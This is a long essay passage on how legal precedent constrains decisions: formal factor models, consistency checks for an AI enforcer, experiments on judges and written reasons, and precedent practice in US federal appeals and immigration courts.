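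In Castro the threat concerned the following week, so the officers had a whole day to ask for a warrant. The court ruled for the owner and gave that time as its reason. The distinction is permitted because having time to get a warrant was not among the facts in Adler. Stated as an amendment to a rule, the decision lets police search a phone if a life is in danger, unless they had time to get a warrant. The court could not have written "unless they read private messages", because that rule would give the wrong result in Adler. Under Alexander and Sherwin's account, the court would have had to uphold the search or overrule Adler.

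The officers in Diaz also had time to get a warrant, but they looked only at the phone's location data and read no messages. The judge thinks that danger to life should always prevail and wants to uphold the search. But there was also danger in Castro, and the officers in Diaz had time to get a warrant, so upholding the search would conflict with Castro. Unless she can overrule Castro, she must rule for the owner.

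She would have been free if the Castro court had worded its reason differently, even with the same facts and result. If it had relied on both messages and time together, it would have settled only cases with both factors, and Diaz has just one of them.

All five combinations that remain open involve erasure. Suppose the next case has all four factors. If the court upholds the search because of erasure alone, it settles all five, but if it relies on danger and erasure together, it settles only two. It cannot uphold the search because of danger alone, since that reason would contradict Castro. So the model restricts the reasons a court may give as well as the results it may reach.

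With the broader reason, three decisions (Adler, Castro and the new one) would have turned "reasonable" into a complete rule for these four factors, without any court having to announce it. Under that rule, police could search the phone if someone is about to erase it, or if a life is in danger and there is no time to get a warrant.

### Splitting a case into issues

Real areas of law have many more factors, and each one doubles the number of possible combinations. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) takes its factors from CATO, an older computer system for arguing about American trade secrets law. In these disputes, one business claims that another has misused its confidential information. CATO has 13 factors for each side, such as bribing an employee or disclosing the secret to outsiders. That makes 2^26 possible case descriptions, or about 67 million, so a lawyer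 who wants to avoid a precedent can almost always find a factor that distinguishes it. The reason model reduces this problem, but Bench-Capon thinks it falls far short of removing it.

His solution is to compare cases one issue at a time. A business that sues has to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. To count as a trade secret, the information must be valuable and the business must have tried to keep it secret. Bench-Capon continues until he has a tree of small questions, each with at most five inputs. Five inputs give 2^5 = 32 combinations, and most of the questions have fewer. For instance, whether the business took enough care with outsiders depends only on whether it disclosed the secret to them and whether it restricted what they could do with it. Those two inputs give four combinations, one of which is impossible because a business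 can't restrict a disclosure it never made.

Bench-Capon adds up the questions and finds that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree under the result model, and fewer still under the reason model. An earlier prediction program used over 180 trade secrets cases, so the number looks attainable.

Comparing cases issue by issue also prevents some irrelevant distinctions. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, an Alabama court held that the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade could be a trade secret even if others could easily copy it. The defendants had allegedly broken a confidence. Suppose a later defendant bribed an employee instead. A court that compares the cases as wholes could use this difference to disregard *Mason* entirely, even on whether something easy to copy can be a secret. A court that compares them by issue would still have to follow *Mason* on that question.

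The figure of 150 holds only if each precedent settles a combination that no earlier one had settled. In practice, common combinations come up repeatedly and some rare ones may never reach a court, so a real system would probably need many more decisions and still have gaps.

Drawing the tree also takes legal judgment. Bench-Capon counts a business's security measures as evidence both that its information was valuable and that it tried to keep the information secret, because this seems to match the court's reasoning in *Mason*. Someone else could reasonably have drawn the tree differently, which would change the outcome of some later cases.

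### Conflicting precedents and higher courts

The test assumes a consistent case base, but real courts sometimes contradict one another. Applied strictly, the test fails every decision made after a single conflict, because the case base remains inconsistent whatever the new court does. A checker could avoid this by comparing the new decision with each earlier one separately, but it might then find two precedents that require opposite results.

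*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example from trade secrets law. In one case, the owner of a secret had protected it but had also disclosed it to outsiders, and others could work it out from the product. The owner won. In a second case, the owner had protected the secret and the defendant had obtained it by deception, but others could again work it out from the product. The defendant won, although the owner's case was stronger than in the first. A third case combines all four factors. It is at least as strong for the owner as the first case and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so under the result model the two precedents require different winners.

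The facts alone cannot resolve this conflict, so Di Florio and colleagues add which court decided each case and when. Their method, set out in formal logic rather than as software, first discards precedents from courts that have no authority over the court now deciding, and then those overruled by a court with the power to do so. A decision that disregarded a binding precedent, which lawyers call *per incuriam*, also loses its force, though a lower court must still follow such a decision from a higher court. Among the precedents that remain, the latest decision of the highest court prevails.

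Their longer example is based on the English civil courts. The High Court has to decide a new case, and six earlier decisions are relevant. Two come from county courts, which do not bind it. The Supreme Court overruled one of its own earlier decisions, so that one no longer counts, and neither does another court's decision that ignored the Supreme Court's newer ruling. Of the two precedents left, the one for the defendant comes from the Supreme Court and the one for the plaintiff comes from a lower court, so the defendant wins.

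These steps affect one another, so nobody can apply them just once in order. If a court overruled a precedent while ignoring another precedent that bound it, the overruling has no effect and the old precedent regains its authority. But a court makes no mistake by ignoring a precedent that has already lost its authority. Anyone using the method therefore has to trace each precedent back through the decisions it followed or rejected.

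The conflict may remain even then. Di Florio and colleagues allow decisions from the same day or week to count as simultaneous, since the second court may not have been able to read the first court's reasons. If one court issues two contradictory rulings in the same week, the method allows both outcomes, and somebody has to choose between them.

Anyone applying the method must also decide whether each court is bound by its own past decisions. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) treats the UK Supreme Court as bound by its own decisions except in cases specially marked as able to overrule them. The 2025 version treats it as not bound at all. Both choices are defensible, because the court is not formally bound but normally follows its earlier decisions. If the court contradicts an earlier decision in an unmarked case, however, the new decision overrules the old one in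 the 2025 version but not in the 2024 one.

Overruling can also reopen questions that seemed settled. Suppose that Diaz reaches a higher court, which upholds the search because of danger and thereby overrules Castro. If Castro is deleted from the case base, the remaining rankings are that danger outweighs messages and that danger outweighs time. Neither ranking settles a later case in which the owner has both messages and time in their favor, as in Castro itself. A human court would probably explain how much of Castro it meant to reject. The operator of a case base would need to record that explanation, since deleting the case would lose it.

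### What a program can check

Once someone has recorded the factors, reason and winner in each case, a program can check a new decision for consistency by comparing it with every earlier decision for the other side. Auditing a collection of 10,000 decisions takes at most 25 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer. The program can also list the combinations of factors that precedent has not yet settled.

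A failed check identifies the precedent that the new decision contradicts, which gives anyone contesting the decision a specific argument. If the judge in Diaz upheld the search, the phone's owner could cite Castro and point to time, the only factor that weighs against the police in both cases.

Splitting a case into issues keeps the explanation short enough for a person to follow. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a dispute in which Boeing accused a supplier, Sierracin, of misusing its designs for cockpit windows. Only two issues were in dispute. On the first, Boeing had shown the designs to outsiders but had restricted their use. On the second, Boeing had disclosed the designs to Sierracin in negotiations, but Sierracin knew they were confidential. For each issue, the explanation cites a precedent in which a court had already preferred the factor that favored Boeing. The reader can look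 up those two cases and ask for more detail only if needed.

Similar checks can apply to an AI enforcer, even if nobody can read the numbers inside it. An AI enforcer that takes a list of factors and rules for one side is a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories. Liu and colleagues proved that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier meets three conditions: it reaches the result of each case from the court's reason and the opposing factors alone, it covers every possible combination of factors, and it never switches its ruling against a side because that side has gained a factor or its opponent has lost one.

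An auditor could test the second condition by trying all 16 combinations of the four factors, including those in which one side has no factors in its favor. If the AI enforcer upholds a search when there is danger but rejects it when there is also a risk of erasure, it fails the test. The test is less conclusive for systems that give past cases to a language model, because the model reads whole documents and may react to details outside the listed factors.

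A set of decisions can pass the check and still be unfair. If the police win every case, the case base is consistent, because a conflict requires at least one decision for each side. The check also does not detect circular rankings. Suppose four courts each decide a case with one factor on each side. The first ranks danger above messages, the second ranks messages above erasure, the third ranks erasure above time, and the fourth ranks time above danger. No two of these decisions conflict, so the case base passes, although no single ranking of the four factors fits all four decisions.

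### Who decides that a factor is present

All of these checks take the list of factors as given, and the list may decide the case. Suppose police had three hours before a search, a life was in danger, and they read the owner's messages. If three hours was enough time to get a warrant, Castro requires the court to rule for the owner. If it was not, the facts match Baker, and Adler requires the court to rule for the police. A judge who dislikes Castro can therefore avoid applying it by finding that the officers had no time to get a warrant. Her decision will pass the consistency check, and the program will report that precedent required it.

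Many factors are matters of degree in this way. Bench-Capon points out that the American legal summary behind CATO lists the "extent" of a business's security measures and the "ease or difficulty" of copying its information as things for courts to consider. CATO has one factor for adequate measures and another for no measures at all, so neither may apply to a business that took some measures but not enough. Disclosure to outsiders counts for the defendant, and if it goes far enough, the information enters the public domain, which is a separate, stronger factor. Someone has to decide the point at which each factor applies.

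Courts can treat these findings as precedents too. Researchers have extended the reason model to facts that vary by degree, so a ruling that three hours was long enough can bind a court faced with four hours. But four hours in the middle of the night may give officers less chance of reaching a judge than three hours on a weekday morning. More detailed factors leave less room for judgment, but someone must still apply them to the facts.

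How much this matters depends on the field. Bench-Capon suggests that officials who decide welfare claims from an application form can often read the factors straight from the answers. An AI enforcer that reviews police searches would have to extract them from reports, recordings and conflicting testimony. A consistency check would be much less useful there if independent readers of the same file found different factors.

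A decider who cannot deny that a factor is present may be able to introduce a new one, such as the fact that the phone belonged to a journalist. Courts need this freedom because early cases never reveal everything that matters. But the reason model does not test whether a new factor deserves to count, and if deciders can add whatever they like, no precedent will bind them. Alexander and Sherwin's worry about certainty is most persuasive here. One response would be to have someone other than the decider approve new factors.

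These models also assume that a factor favours the same side whenever it appears, which some philosophers reject. For example, the youth of a phone's owner seems to count against searching the phone, because it makes the intrusion worse. But it may count in favour of the search if the owner is a missing child whom the police are trying to find.

Identifying the reason for a past decision also takes judgment. The court in *Mason* did not mention that the drink was unique, so Bench-Capon infers that security measures alone outweighed the ease of copying it. This is sensible, but the judges may have taken the drink's uniqueness for granted. An operator could remove this doubt by requiring an AI enforcer to name its reasons from the list of factors. But the system could then limit what each decision commits it to by always naming every factor on the winning side, which would in effect turn the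 reason model into the result model.

Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, argues that factor models are of limited use in civil-law systems, where courts mostly argue about what a statute's words mean. His example is a Polish tax case from 2011 about the phrase "incurring the cost". The tax authority thought that a company had to have actually incurred the cost, while the company thought that documenting the cost and recording it in its books was enough. The Supreme Administrative Court agreed with the company, largely because the company's reading fitted the accounting rules. A list of factors for each side would miss what the court decided. Araszkiewicz would instead record the winning interpretation, the rejected ones, and the grounds for choosing between them.

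Whoever codes past decisions for an AI enforcer will therefore have considerable power over later ones. Bench-Capon coded the cases in his paper himself, and he warns readers not to rely on his coding in court. If an operator published only the coded factors, outsiders could check the logic but not whether the officers really had time to get a warrant.

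## Experiments with judges on precedent and written reasons

A program can check whether a ruling is consistent with the precedents in a case base, but not whether they influenced the judge, who might have ruled the same way without reading them. To test for influence, researchers have given judges the same case with different precedents, assigned at random. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the precedents must have changed some of the decisions.

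### A general's appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal. The judges, who were attending a seminar at Harvard, read the case documents and imagined sitting on the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

The defendant had headed a national army that supplied an armed group in the Bosnian war with ammunition, fuel and training, and paid many of the group's officers. He knew that the group was shelling and killing civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The only question on appeal was whether the help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides accepted that he had supported the group's war effort only in general, so if specific direction was required, the court had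 to acquit him.

Some judges received *Šainović*, in which the Appeals Chamber had held that aiding and abetting does not require specific direction. The others received *Vasiljević*, in which the Chamber had included specific direction in its definition of aiding and abetting. Neither precedent settled the appeal, because *Šainović* concerned an officer who had helped soldiers of his own army, and the definition in *Vasiljević* was dicta.

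Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character. In the briefs and facts reproduced in the study's *Online Appendix*, he was either Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired a nationalist party and showed no regret, or Ante Horvat, a Croat who later joined a reconciliation commission and expressed deep regret. These details might affect his sentence but are irrelevant to whether he committed the crime.

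The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Spamann and Klöhn calculated that a gap this large would arise less than one time in a hundred if the defendant's character made no difference. The choice of precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant.

No judge's written reasons mentioned the defendant's character. The judges wrote about the precedent, other legal points and policy, so someone who read only their reasons would not have learned why the two defendants fared so differently. The judges were not necessarily lying, since a judge may believe every argument she writes without noticing that she found it more persuasive because she disliked the defendant. The experiment only compares groups, so it cannot identify such a judge.

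The evidence about precedent is weaker than the evidence about character, because 32 judges are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose 13 of 16 judges had upheld the conviction with one precedent and 8 of 16 with the other. A gap at least that large would still arise by chance 13% of the time, according to a standard statistical test.

The prosecution's brief also mistakenly stated, in one of its three references to *Šainović*, that the Appeals Chamber had "required" specific direction rather than "rejected" it. The researchers concluded from the judges' written reasons that this misled nobody. But their own results give reason to doubt that written reasons reveal everything that influenced a judge.

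### A stronger precedent in seven countries

*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The American group came from the 2016 study, so this was not a new test of that study's result. The final version appeared in 2021 as *Judges in the Lab*.

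Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent, the real decision behind their fictional case. In 2013 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former head of the Yugoslav army, because he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. The researchers changed the names and kept the relevant facts. Under the rule model, the result model and the reason model, the judges had to acquit unless they were prepared to overrule this decision.

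Most judges who received it upheld the conviction anyway. Compared with *Šainović*, the share upholding the conviction was only six percentage points lower with the *Perišić* decision and five points lower with *Vasiljević*. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.19. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the precedent made no difference, and researchers usually look for 0.05 or less. The gap between the two defendants was nine points, with a p-value of 0.06.

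After deciding the appeal, each judge chose a prison sentence. The instructions gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, again chosen at random, and judges who saw a higher number tended to choose a longer sentence. The correlation was weak (0.16) but statistically significant (p < 0.01).

Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent affected the judges, if at all, not much more than these irrelevant details did. Their figures are also compatible with a larger effect. They measured the effect in odds, meaning the number of judges who upheld the conviction divided by the number who did not. The odds with *Šainović* were between 0.7 and 4.0 times the odds with *Perišić*, according to a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If 78% of judges upheld the conviction with *Perišić*, which is roughly what the reported figures imply, the range for *Šainović*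 is 71% to 93%. So the precedent may have had no effect, or it may have changed about 15 decisions in every hundred. Both effects are also too uncertain for the study to establish that precedent mattered less than the defendant's character.

Results from the two common-law countries, the United States and India, did not support the traditional view. American judges upheld the conviction more often when they received *Perišić*, the precedent that favoured the defendant, than when they received *Šainović*, which did not. Every Indian judge who received *Perišić* upheld the conviction. Judges who mentioned precedent in their reasons seemed somewhat more responsive to it, with an eleven-point gap between *Šainović* and *Perišić*, but the p-value was 0.14.

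### Chinese judges who did not mention precedent

China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for a small set of official Guiding Cases (92 by the end of 2017). In past surveys, most Chinese judges said that precedent played at most a marginal role in their decisions. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019) analysed the Chinese part of the seven-country experiment separately, and its results differed from those surveys. The 48 judges came from courts in Zhejiang, a wealthy eastern province, and were attending classes on academic writing. The table shows how many upheld the conviction.

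| Precedent | Vuković (unsympathetic) | Horvat (sympathetic) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Šainović* (weakly against the defendant) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 86% |
| *Vasiljević* (weakly for him) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 82% |
| *Perišić*, disguised (strongly for him) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 40% |

The p-value for the differences between the three precedents was 0.02. The judges spent an average of nearly three minutes on the precedent and less than one minute on the tribunal's statute. Yet only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and the differences remained when the researchers left those 14 out.

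The American judges, by contrast, generally discussed precedent and often claimed to be following it, though it had no detectable effect on their decisions. If both results are right, a reader of the written reasons would wrongly conclude that precedent guided the American judges and that most of the Chinese judges ignored it.

Even an explicit mention of precedent can reveal very little about how a judge decided. One Chinese judge began a list of reasons with the single word "Precedent" and then acquitted the defendant, although the precedent supported the prosecution.

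The Chinese result rests on few judges. Only ten received the *Perišić* decision, and five of the six acquittals in that group were for the sympathetic Horvat. Seven of the 48 judges wrote reasons that did not seem to respond to the law or the facts. Without those seven judges, the p-value for the three precedents rises to 0.10.

The Chinese judges also stand out from those in the other countries. By rough arithmetic, their gap alone would produce a difference of about eight points between *Šainović* and *Perišić* across the six countries that used both, which is more than the six points in the full results. Precedent therefore had little or no effect on average elsewhere. Chinese judges may be more responsive to precedent, but the result could also be due to chance. If precedent had no effect in any of the seven countries, the probability that at least one would show a p-value of 0.02 or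 lower would still be about 13%.

Other evidence from China supports the result. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Zhiyu Li, who gave Chinese judges a three-sentence criminal case and told some of them how another court had decided. This changed the judges' view of whether a provision for leniency applied, but not the sentence they recommended. Chinese lawyers also report searching for earlier decisions and giving them to judges. Liu and colleagues point out that this hidden use of precedent favours people who can afford a specialist lawyer, because others cannot learn which decisions matter.

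### A car accident and a choice between two laws

An international war-crimes appeal is unusual work for almost any judge, so Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary dispute over a car accident. They registered their plan for the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result afterwards.

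The accident had connections with Kansas and Nebraska, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Federal courts decide this by following the approach of the state they sit in. Some states use a rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, and others use a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann placed the court in either Wyoming or South Dakota, so that some judges had to apply the rule and others the standard. They also varied where the accident happened, where the parties lived, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

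In the published paper, Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. In a January 2021 draft, they had described the evidence about rules as stronger. They also reported in the draft that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

This time, the judges showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic party. The 45-point gap in the 2016 study therefore looks less typical, especially as the gap across the seven countries was only nine points. A car accident may simply arouse weaker feelings than a war crime.

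In a summary published on a law blog (Lutzi 2023, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*), Klerman and Spamann also report that judges favoured plaintiffs somewhat under both the rule and the standard. They found, too, that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the older rule would have required.

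This looks like rulification inside a single decision, and it fits Schauer's suggestion that people adopt rules to avoid an open choice. But the place of the accident is also one of the connections judges must consider under the standard, so a judge could have sincerely weighed everything and still reached the same answer as the rule.

### Writing reasons before deciding

In the war-crimes experiment, the judges entered their decision and their reasons on the same page, so they could choose a result first and then look for arguments. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether serving Chinese judges would decide differently if they had to write their reasons first. He gave some of them information designed to make them dislike a defendant. The information had significantly less influence on judges who wrote their reasons before deciding than on judges who went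 straight to a decision.

Liu then replaced the writing with a compulsory period of deliberation, which had a similar effect. The benefit may therefore come largely from slowing judges down, and little from writing out reasons. In a third experiment, judges delegated the writing, much as American judges often leave a first draft to their law clerks, and this reinforced the bias. Requiring reasons for every decision may therefore achieve little if someone else writes them after the judge has made up her mind.

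Judges who give in to a bias can also find respectable arguments for the result. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) again found that irrelevant facts influenced Chinese judges, who justified their decisions with a range of ordinary legal techniques. A biased opinion may therefore look like competent legal work, which makes bias harder to detect by reading opinions.

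Katz and Zamir studied another kind of departure from the law, which arises in what they call hard cases, where the formal rule conflicts with what seems fair on the facts. They ran four pre-registered experiments on whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule in such cases. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, a summary of Katz's research, reports that judges who provided written justifications tended to follow formal law more and their sense of fairness less. The summary doesn't give figures for this effect.

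Following rules more closely is not always better, since a judge who has to give reasons may penalise the doctor speeding to an emergency when she would otherwise have excused him. But it should make decisions easier to predict, and may also make it harder for a judge to favour a party merely because she likes him. The same summary describes a separate experiment in which telling judges to keep to the plain meaning of a text significantly reduced this kind of bias.

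Katz and Zamir also tested how precedents carry over between hard and easy cases, and whether giving reasons changes this. Suppose a court refuses to enforce a deadline against someone who was in hospital. A later judge might cite that decision to excuse a person who simply forgot, although the rule works fairly there. In the opposite direction, a court that enforced the deadline against the forgetful person might make a later judge readier to enforce it against the patient. Both possibilities matter for rulification. If exceptions spread to easy cases, rules will erode, and if routine decisions spread to hard cases, rules will harden where they do the most damage. (In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir put hard cases of this kind to language models.)

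### What the laboratory leaves out

The war-crimes experiment asked judges to work with unfamiliar law, and defenders of precedent can reasonably object to this. Only 7% of the American judges and 2% of the Chinese judges said they knew any international criminal law. The precedents ran to more than 15,000 words, so nobody could read one in full in the time available. Unfamiliarity could have made the judges rely more on precedent, because they had little else to guide them, or less, because they could not tell how much it mattered. The car-accident experiment largely answers this objection, and the law still had little visible effect there.

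The crimes may also have been so grave that precedent had little effect on the judges' decisions. Spamann and colleagues wanted a close case, but 81% of the judges upheld the conviction. The researchers suspect that the judges were reacting to atrocities far worse than anything in their own courtrooms. In Argentina, 94% upheld it, although good authority in Argentine law supported the defendant's position.

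Another fair objection is that *Šainović* and *Vasiljević* were weak precedents. Under the logical models, a judge could have ruled either way after reading one of them, so the American judges did not disobey precedent. But a weak precedent can still persuade, and evidence suggests that these materials could. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools in what appears to be the same experiment. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the law and not with sympathy for the defendant, while the judges' decisions showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps law school trains students to look for the governing authority, while experience teaches judges to consider whether the result is right.

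Even the disguised *Perišić* decision was a horizontal precedent, meaning one from the same court. An appeals court can usually depart from its own decisions, and some judges may have thought the acquittal was a mistake worth correcting. Vertical precedents, which come from a higher court, leave judges much less choice. In *Barnes v. Felix*, Judge Higginbotham applied a rule he openly considered wrong. His own appeals court had made that rule, but a panel of its judges could not simply discard it.

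Spamann and colleagues accept that precedent can be powerful. Their example is *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Every American court has followed it, including courts that had previously decided the other way. But Spamann and colleagues point out that lower courts risk reversal if they disobey, and that everyone understands what *Obergefell* decided. The *Obergefell* opinion cited more than a hundred precedents, none of them directly on point. They suspect that precedent has little effect on decisions like this one, however prominent it is in the reasoning.

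No higher court could reverse the judges in these experiments, and no colleague or journalist would learn how they had voted. Anonymity encourages honest behaviour, but it also removes several of the usual reasons for following precedent. If judges follow precedent mainly because others can hold them to it, they may follow it much more closely in real cases where the losing party can appeal than they did in these experiments.

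Evidence from working courts is harder to obtain. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes an experiment in which law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. Judges cited those cases more often as a result, and the articles influenced the wording of their opinions. So judges are more likely to use a precedent that is easy to find and understand, even when the explanation comes from a source with no legal authority. But a judge can add a citation to a decision she would have made anyway, as many of the American judges in the war-crimes experiment seem to have done.

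## Precedent and reasons where decisions number in the thousands or millions

The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the decisions of America's immigration judges. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that people filed nearly 100,000 appeals in the year to September 2025, and the Board now has 15 members. If they shared the appeals equally and worked 2,000 hours a year, each appeal would get about 18 minutes. The judges in the war-crimes experiment had 55. (Staff lawyers do much of the Board's drafting, so this is only a rough comparison.)

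Institutions that decide this many cases usually let only a few decisions bind later ones, give shorter reasons, or do both. An AI enforcer could face similar volumes, but it could write reasons with far less work than a judge. Whether it should follow the same practices may therefore depend on whether they exist because writing reasons takes so much work or for some other reason.

### Federal appeals that set no precedent

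Lawyers call the non-binding opinions of the American federal appeals courts "unpublished", though these opinions are usually available online. According to U.S. Courts (2025), 85.9% of decisions on the merits in the year to September 2025 were unpublished (20,885 of 24,318). The share ranged from 61.9% in the First Circuit, based in Boston, to 92.2% in the Ninth, which covers the western states. The national share was about 68% in 1990, according to an older U.S. Courts series. Since then the number of published opinions has roughly halved, from about 6,600 a year to 3,400.

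About 94% of the unpublished decisions in the 2025 figures still contained reasons. Nearly all the rest came from the Eighth Circuit, which decided more than half of its cases without comment. Heavy caseloads in these courts have therefore mostly reduced the number of binding decisions rather than the number with reasons.

The most direct challenge to the practice by judges also came from the Eighth Circuit. Faye Anastasoff wanted a tax refund of $6,436, and the government argued that she had claimed it too late, citing *Christie*, an unpublished 1992 decision of the same court. Under a court rule, unpublished opinions had no precedential effect, but in 2000 a three-judge panel held the rule unconstitutional. The panel thought the "judicial power" that the Constitution gives federal courts did not include a power to make decisions that the court could later disregard.

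The principle obliged the panel to follow *Christie* and rule against Anastasoff. Another appeals court had just decided the same question the other way, and she asked the full Eighth Circuit, which can overrule its panels, to rehear the case. The government then paid her $11,437.32, including interest, and gave up its interpretation of the law. Arnold (2000), in *Faye Anastasoff v. United States*, explained for the full court that no dispute remained. The court withdrew the panel's opinion and left the constitutional question open.

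The next year, the Ninth Circuit asked a California lawyer why it should not discipline him for citing an unpublished decision, and he relied on the withdrawn opinion in his defense. In the court's opinion in *Hart v. Massanari*, Kozinski (2001) rejected this argument. He wrote that eighteenth-century judges treated earlier cases as evidence of the law and departed from those they thought mistaken. Strict precedent needs a clear hierarchy of courts and accurate reports of their decisions, and neither existed until the nineteenth century. Because nobody yet followed strict precedent, the Constitution's framers could hardly have taken it for granted.

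Kozinski's practical argument, which is more relevant to an AI enforcer, is that few courts, if any, have time to write a precedent for every appeal. An unpublished decision is more or less a letter to people who already know the facts. A precedent has to state every relevant fact and leave out the irrelevant ones, since later lawyers could use a stray detail as a spurious ground for distinguishing it. The judge must also choose words that will work in cases nobody has thought of yet.

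He added that courts should not do it even if they had the time. Lawyers learn nothing new from a tenth opinion on the same facts, but its wording will differ slightly, and somebody will argue that the difference matters. An AI enforcer would make this problem worse, because it could write thousands of careful opinions that express one idea in hundreds of ways.

The reason model supports part of this argument. In the phone-search example, Adler had already settled everything that Baker settled, so a case base could omit Baker without loss. But someone has to recognise that a case is redundant when deciding it, and *Christie* suggests that judges can get this wrong. The Eighth Circuit left that decision unpublished, but another appeals court later answered the same legal question differently.

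Reading precedents also takes resources. Levin objected in *Fairness and precedent* that the panel's ruling would produce a great many of them and do most harm to litigants with the fewest resources. Liu and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint about China, where hidden precedents favour people who can afford a specialist lawyer. The two complaints are compatible, because a small number of precedents that are easy to find would probably serve people without much money best.

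A national rule settled part of the dispute in 2007. Under the text in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 32.1. Citing Judicial Dispositions* (2026), a court may not stop anyone from citing an unpublished decision issued since the start of 2007. If the decision is not in a public database, the party citing it must supply a copy. Sykes notes that the committees behind the rule declined to say whether these decisions count as precedent. So a lawyer can now show a panel that the court decided a similar case differently last year, but the panel does not have to follow that decision.

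### Immigration appeals without opinions

The Board of Immigration Appeals is part of the Justice Department, not an independent court. The Attorney General, who heads the department, appoints the Board's members and can overrule its decisions. In 2002, to clear a large backlog, the department had most appeals decided by one member instead of three and greatly expanded the use of "affirmance without opinion".

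An affirmance without opinion is a standard order that upholds the immigration judge's result without necessarily endorsing the judge's reasoning. The Board can issue one despite errors it considers harmless. The person who lost cannot tell from the order which argument failed or why, and later deciders have nothing in it to follow. Many more people then took their cases to the federal courts, which had to review the immigration judge's decision because the Board had given no reasoning. Some of the work the Board saved therefore went to federal judges.

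In February 2026 the department tried to go further with *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), from the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the immigration courts. The Board would have dismissed appeals without considering their merits unless it chose to hear them, and the usual deadline for filing an appeal would have fallen from 30 days to 10. The department justified this by saying that the Board had upheld only 123 of 55,065 appeals in about two years. Former Appellate Immigration Judges (2026) replied in a public comment that the 123 figure was probably a dramatic undercount.

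In March, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the rule's main provisions in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). He found that the department had not met the requirements for public comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Toss Immigrant Appeals Blocked by Federal Judge* (2026). Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026) reports that those provisions were still not in effect in June.

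### Who picks the immigration precedents

Few of the Board's decisions become precedents, which bind immigration judges across the country. Bustillo and Mukherjee (2026), in *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy*, counted 70 precedents in 2025, the most in any year since 2009. A former Board member told them that two or three dozen a year used to be normal. The department's figures imply about 28,000 appeals a year, not counting bond cases, so roughly one decision in 400 became a precedent. In the federal appeals courts, about one decision in seven does.

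The pace has since increased. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025* (2026) lists 186 decisions since 20 January 2025. Subtracting the 70 leaves more than 100 for 2026, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of decision.

The government won 97% of the cases published in 2025, at least 30 percentage points above the average for the previous 16 years. Bustillo and Mukherjee used an AI tool to classify who had won, and reporters checked its results. A Justice Department spokesperson said that the decisions "reflect straightforward interpretations of clear statutory language". The percentage does not disprove this, and it does not cover unpublished appeals. But it does limit what immigration judges can learn from the new precedents, because they have many recent decisions to cite when they refuse bond and hardly any when they grant it.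 Precedents this one-sided would also easily pass the consistency check described earlier.

Some of these precedents turn a standard into something close to a rule. Granting asylum is partly discretionary, but under *Matter of B-S-A-N-*, judges should generally deny it to people from highly developed democracies, except in extraordinary circumstances. Under *Matter of Garcia Martinez*, a request to waive court fees is presumptively invalid if the applicant is an adult who is not in detention and enters zero for every kind of income.

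*Matter of Yajure Hurtado* went further and held that immigration judges have no power to grant bond to people who entered the country without being admitted. Several federal judges have criticised the detention policy behind it. Bustillo and Mukherjee report that in January 2026 EOIR's leaders nevertheless told immigration judges to keep following the precedent.

Many of the others only weigh the facts of one case. In one, the Board found that a man recently arrested for trafficking a large quantity of cocaine was too dangerous to release, which gives judges very little guidance in less obvious cases.

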